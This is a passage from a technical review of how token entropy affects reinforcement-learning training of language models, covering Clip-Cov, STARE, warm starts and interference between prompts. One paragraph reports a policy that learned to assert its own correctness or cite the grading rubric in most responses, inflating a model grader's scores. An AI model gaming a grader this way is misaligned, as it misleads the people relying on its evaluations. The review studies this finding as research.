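Other researchers found smaller benefits. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Cov matched GRPO's average accuracy of 45.0% and raised pass@64 from 71.3% to 75.8%. KL-Cov lowered accuracy to 43.5% but raised pass@64 to 74.4%. Dropping a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages gave 44.9% accuracy and 73.1% pass@64, so selecting tokens by covariance made almost no difference to average accuracy. Hao and colleagues found that Clip-Cov beat GRPO by 1.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter model but trailed it by 1.7 points on a 14-billion-parameter model.

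In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH500 within 400 steps and did not recover. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most groups had no variation in reward and GRPO could not correct the problem. This result comes from a single run, and the 3-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy among models of its size.

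Verma had better results with Clip-Cov on a search agent, after several other attempts to control entropy had failed. Entropy oscillated at first, then settled and drifted slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, while accuracy on single-search questions improved. Clip-Cov can therefore keep entropy steady in one run but not prevent failure in another, so developers also need to monitor response length, answer format and reward variance.

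### STARE

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, control entropy by giving more weight to unlikely tokens in successful responses. Their analysis divides updates into four kinds:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Response did better than average | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Response did worse than average | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A policy samples likely tokens more often, so in successful responses the updates that lower entropy outnumber those that raise it. As entropy falls, unlikely tokens become even rarer, which worsens the imbalance.

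STARE takes the least likely 10% of tokens in responses with positive advantages and multiplies their advantages by 1.1. It does this only while average entropy is below a target of 0.3, and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged. The baseline in the table is GRPO with dynamic sampling, and the figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Baseline | STARE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.5% | 65.9% |
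| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with tools | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.1% | 60.7% |

The gains of 3.4 to 5.9 points are larger than most of those from Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, and they appear in all six settings. Longer training may be part of the reason. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the baseline's entropy was close to zero by step 1,000, and its AIME accuracy peaked at about the same time. With STARE, entropy stayed near the target and accuracy kept rising until the run ended at step 5,000. A comparison after only a few hundred steps could have missed most of this benefit.

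Both methods in this experiment made a single update per batch, so clipping did not cause the baseline's collapse. The most likely cause is the positive covariance between probability and advantage, which an analyst could have looked for in the starting model.

But Luo and colleagues also found that very small changes to the advantages can affect how entropy evolves. Without the target, multiplying the selected advantages by 1.01 slowed the collapse, and 1.05 made entropy rise steadily. At 2.0, it grew out of control. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the multiplier needed to reverse entropy's direction gets closer to 1 as responses get longer. This fits the first-step measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, where large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled out. An estimate of the covariance could therefore be off by only a few percent of these contributions and still give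 the wrong direction for entropy.

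## Does starting entropy predict the result of training?

Developers often give a model a warm start before reinforcement learning by training it on a stronger model's output. Some warm starts leave much more token entropy than others. If starting entropy predicted the result, developers could measure it and choose a warm start without running the full training. In the comparisons so far, very low starting entropy has sometimes led to poor results, but ranking warm starts by entropy has often failed to predict how their results would rank.

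### Three warm starts for one vision-language model

*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) compares three warm starts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The teacher was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Two of the warm starts used supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions, one with a system prompt for the task and one without. The third used distillation on solutions the student wrote itself.

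Fine-tuning treats one token at each position as right and every other token as wrong, so a model that fits a single solution perfectly has zero entropy. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, which may give several tokens a substantial probability. A distilled model could therefore plausibly have higher entropy than a fine-tuned one, but this is not guaranteed, because the student may concentrate on the teacher's most likely tokens.

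Early in reinforcement learning, the distilled model's entropy was between 0.10 and 0.16, while the fine-tuned models' entropy stayed between 0.015 and 0.04. Shen puts the initial gap at roughly a factor of five to eight.

| Warm start | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@16 after GRPO | Best validation accuracy during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 74.4% | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with system prompt | 69.2% | 72.4% | 53.8% |
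| Fine-tuning without system prompt | 72.4% | 73.5% | 53.1% |

The distilled model initially led by 2.0 to 5.2 points at pass@16, although the confidence interval for the smaller lead included zero. After GRPO, all three models were within 1.1 points of each other, mainly because the fine-tuned models had improved. The entropy gap lasted much longer, and near step 680 the distilled model's entropy was still 0.067 to 0.11. On MathVista, a broader test of mathematics with images, all six models (three before GRPO and three after) were within 1.2 points at pass@16.

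The warm starts also differed in their data. The fine-tuned models trained on the 807 problems that the teacher solved at least once in four attempts, while the distilled model trained on all 2,101. The other 1,294 problems were harder, and the teacher's predictions may have been less certain on them, so they could have raised both the student's entropy and its pass@16. Shen has not yet tested this by distilling on the 807 problems alone. He also did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

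The choice of task may also have hidden a real effect. Other published methods for the same model and benchmark score between 53.2% and 54.7%, so any warm start may have little room to make a difference.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. A language model graded each response against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and the teacher saw the rubric in both warm starts. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3% when warm-started with distillation and 60.7% when warm-started with fine-tuning. The corresponding scores were 63.4% and 52.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 63.2% and 61.2% for Qwen2.5-3B.

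Wang, Shi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B for their main entropy comparison. The two warm starts reached similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuned models had much lower entropy. This fits the idea that higher entropy helps, but Qwen2.5-3B also had the smallest difference in final scores. They caution that entropy alone does not explain the gains.

Fine-tuning can also teach habits that entropy does not measure. On a science benchmark, a keyword search found claims of correctness or references to the rubric in 75.2% of responses from the policy that started from the fine-tuned model and 1.7% of responses from the policy that started from the distilled model. When the grader was told to ignore such claims, the first policy's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. The model may have learned the habit from its fine-tuning examples, which the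 teacher wrote under instructions to maximise the rubric score.

### Longer fine-tuning before GRPO

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, come closest to directly testing entropy as a predictor. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems and saved checkpoints at points from 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each of five checkpoints and repeated the experiment with three seeds. They measured entropy at the start of the response, so it reflects the model's uncertainty at one position rather than its average over the response.

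| Passes through the data | Starting entropy | Pass@1 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Over the 15 runs, starting entropy had a rank correlation of +0.69 with the highest pass@10 during GRPO, while pass@1 before GRPO had a correlation of −0.75 with it. Choosing a checkpoint for its accuracy before GRPO would therefore have tended to favour those that did worse.

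But entropy ranks the five peaks less accurately than the number of passes through the data, which ranks them perfectly. The checkpoint at 3.8 passes had the second-highest entropy but the second-lowest peak. Entropy may mostly reflect how long fine-tuning lasted, which a developer already knows.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The peak scores, measured with 20 samples per problem, differ by 32.5 points between the first and last checkpoints. In the evaluation after training, which used 128 samples per problem, the gap was only 4.4 points. The last checkpoint scored higher in this evaluation than at its recorded peak, which suggests that the two evaluations are not comparable.

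The pattern did not hold for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Four checkpoints had starting entropies from 0.185 to 0.399, but their highest pass@10 scores were all between 86.1% and 89.1%, and the checkpoint with the most entropy scored lowest. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to success rates. DeepSeek-Coder started above 35%, so most groups would contain both successes and failures. The weakest Qwen policy fell to 2% during GRPO in one seed, when about 85% of groups would contain only failures.

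Raising entropy artificially with label smoothing, which trains the model to give every token in the vocabulary a little probability, made the result worse. With smoothing applied, the checkpoint at 5.8 passes had a pass@1 of 60.0% before GRPO, the highest in the study, but its pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21.4%. This was a single run, but it makes sense that smoothing would not help exploration, because most of the tokens it makes more likely are useless in context.

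Other work supports the narrower warning about very low entropy. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) compared fine-tuned checkpoints as starting points for GRPO. The late checkpoints wrote nearly identical code and had entropy close to zero, which left GRPO few alternatives to compare. *POPE* (2026) reports that when training started from a fine-tuned model, entropy collapsed and did not recover, and the model solved fewer hard problems than one trained with POPE's own method, which provides the opening of a correct solution.

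### Warm starts for agents that use tools

In *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the warm start that kept entropy highest also gave the best result. The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, learned to solve competition mathematics by writing and running Python code. Zhang, He and colleagues collected 45,000 correct solutions from another model and sorted them by how many times each ran code. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on different subsets, then gave each copy the same reinforcement learning.

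The model trained on the 4,000 solutions with at least nine tool calls did best on AIME 2025. The model trained on the full set came second, followed by those trained on the 37,000 solutions with at most five calls and the 22,000 with at most one. The top model also had the highest entropy throughout reinforcement learning.

Accuracy before reinforcement learning would have been misleading here too. In the full training recipe, fine-tuning on the 4,000 solutions lowered AIME 2025 accuracy from 72.7% to 54.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.0%, or 90.0% when the model could write responses three times as long.

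The subsets differed in more than entropy. All the copies trained for six passes, so the copy with 22,000 solutions received over five times as many updates as the one with 4,000, and the extra updates could have lowered its entropy. But the amount of fine-tuning does not explain the whole ranking, because the full set involved the most updates and came second. Tool use is a more likely explanation. The models largely kept the habits in their training data, and a model that runs code many times has more chances to catch its mistakes. The experiment can't separate the benefit of those habits from the benefit of entropy.

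Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E3-TIR*, describe the opposite case, in which fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning often led to very low entropy and stagnating accuracy. Early in training, their method uses a mixture of the model's attempts and branches from expert solutions. The table gives average scores over ten mathematics and question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | E3-TIR |
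|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 43.2% | 44.2% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.0% | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.9% | 45.7% | 47.8% |

Despite the collapse, models that were fine-tuned first still beat those that weren't by about a point. But with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the fine-tuned model did worse on the household tasks of ALFWorld (81.5% with fine-tuning, 86.5% without) and slightly better on a set of simulated science tasks (65.0% against 63.5%).

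E3-TIR kept entropy high and scored best on average, but it also changed the training data, the sampling and the update rule. One of its rules stops failed branches from lowering the probability of the expert opening they share with successful ones. Without that rule, accuracy on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA fell from 51.4% to 15.3%, so entropy is not the only reason the method works.

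The method does use the location of entropy, since it branches from the steps of an expert solution where the policy is most uncertain. Removing the branches lowered HotpotQA accuracy by 4.2 points. But this test didn't include branching from random steps, so it doesn't show whether entropy was a good way to choose where to branch.

### Similar starting entropy, different results

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (*Don't Mask the Environment*, 2026) found that two warm starts with almost the same entropy led to different results. They trained agents to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Fine-tuning usually teaches an agent to predict only its own reasoning and commands, but they also had it predict the terminal's output, either at the same time or in an earlier round of training.

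They then applied the same 135 steps of GRPO and tested the agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts per task. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| What the model learned to predict | Entropy before GRPO | Entropy after GRPO | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own text only | 0.683 | 0.716 | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Its own text and terminal output together | 0.706 | 0.779 | 11.0% | 27.0% |
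| Terminal output first, then its own text | 0.704 | 0.684 | 11.9% | 23.6% |

Joint and sequential training gave starting entropies of 0.706 and 0.704. After GRPO, the jointly trained policy scored 3.4 points higher at pass@16, and the two entropies had moved in opposite directions, so starting entropy did not predict even the later entropy. However, that 3.4-point gap is only three tasks out of 89, and the reported standard errors of 1.0 to 1.3 points do not include variation between training runs.

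The result was similar for Qwen3-4B. The joint and ordinary starts had similar entropy and reward at the beginning of GRPO, but the joint start ended with a higher pass@1, 7.2% against 5.6%. On a separate code-editing benchmark, the joint start rose from 1.0% to 13.9% and the ordinary start from 1.4% to 9.7%.

Higher final entropy did not always mean better results either. ECHO, a variant of reinforcement learning that also trains the policy to predict terminal output, produced the highest final entropy for Qwen3-8B (0.804) but a pass@16 of only 24.7%. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the ordinary agent after GRPO until its entropy matched that of the joint-start agent. None of its pass@k scores changed by more than 0.7 points, and it solved no additional tasks.

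The location of the remaining entropy may help explain the difference. After GRPO, the two agents had about the same entropy over the first few tokens of a command. The joint-start agent had higher entropy later in the command, where options, file paths and numbers usually appear. On one task, it tried starting a virtual machine with 128, then 512, then 1,024 megabytes of memory, and the machine worked with the last setting. None of the lower-entropy agent's attempts included this sequence.

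Average entropy over command tokens, a simple measure of where variability is located before training, would not have predicted the results. It was 0.308 for the ordinary start, 0.321 for the joint start and 0.328 for the sequential start, but the sequential start tied for the lowest pass@16.

The margin between the two most likely tokens in a command is a more promising measure. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues varied the weight of terminal output in fine-tuning. As the weight rose from 0 to 1, the margin shrank and pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0% to 23.6%, with the two intermediate weights giving results in between. That rise is just under two standard errors, and pass@1 fell by 1.3 points over the same range. The sequential start also fits this pattern poorly, because its margin was almost as small as the joint start's but its pass@8 was 21.7%.

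### Diversity lost on unsolved questions

Even a good forecast for each prompt could fail, because training on one prompt can change how the model answers another. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, measured this by treating a training run as a long series of samples. They kept running counts of the training questions the model had solved at least once and the distinct final answers it had given, then drew the same number of samples from the untrained model for comparison.

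The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on sets of 7,500 easier and 3,840 harder mathematics questions. At first, the models solved new questions faster during reinforcement learning than the untrained models did with repeated sampling, but they eventually solved fewer. They also gave fewer distinct answers to questions they had not yet answered correctly.

The rewards on those unsolved questions cannot have caused the loss of diversity, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group is wrong. Song and colleagues used a version of GRPO with a penalty that pulls the policy back towards the untrained model, which should have helped to preserve diversity. They conclude that the loss spread from questions the model had already solved. The comparison of distinct answers is imperfect because the two procedures left different questions unsolved, but this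 does not affect the lower total of solved questions.

The loss can spread from one question to another. Suppose a policy tries algebra 70% of the time and geometry 30% of the time, and one logit controls this choice on two questions. On the first question, algebra always works and geometry never does. On the second, algebra never works and geometry works 10% of the time. The expected gradient towards algebra from the first question is 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.21, while the expected gradient towards geometry from the second is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021. Training on both questions therefore favours algebra on both.

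If the policy ends up trying algebra 99% of the time, its success rate on the second question falls from 3% to 0.1%, and the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success falls from 22% to 0.8%. A Sobol analysis of the second question would show that the choice of approach matters, but not that training on the first question was about to remove the better option.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) calls this effect negative interference. It finds that training tends to concentrate on problems the model already solves often, and proposes training only on problems with low success rates. Song and colleagues instead reward answers the model has rarely given. The simplest version of this bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. Versions that also penalised common answers did better on the test.

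Interference is a reason to test a forecast with a short trial run, like the one on 512 prompts described earlier. Retesting every prompt after the trial would show some of the effects that prompts have on each other, which would not show up in measurements of the starting model alone.

### Few starting points and one entropy figure

Most of these studies compare only three to five starting points for a given model. With three, a measure unrelated to the results would still rank them correctly by chance one time in six. The starting points also differ in their data, amount of training and learned habits, so even a correct ranking would not show that entropy caused the differences in results.

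Other measures may also predict the result of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that a model's performance before reinforcement learning predicted how well the training would work. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends using pass@k at large $k$ and the model's loss on held-out fine-tuning examples. Aphale and Liu cite an $R^2$ of 0.94 for this combination, which means it accounted for 94% of the variance in the results.

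These predictors may work best for comparing models with different abilities. Among Aphale and Liu's five Qwen checkpoints, pass@64 before GRPO ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2%, so it could hardly have predicted their very different peaks. Performance before training was also a misleading guide in that study and in *ASTER*, where warm starts with lower accuracy led to better final results.

None of the studies tests whether the location of variability predicts the result of training better than its amount. Most of them report entropy as an average over many tokens, which does not separate variability in wording from variability in strategy. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues' joint and sequential starts show that models with nearly equal average entropy can reach different results. But the two starts also differed in how they were trained, and nobody estimated which of their uncertain tokens affected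 the reward.
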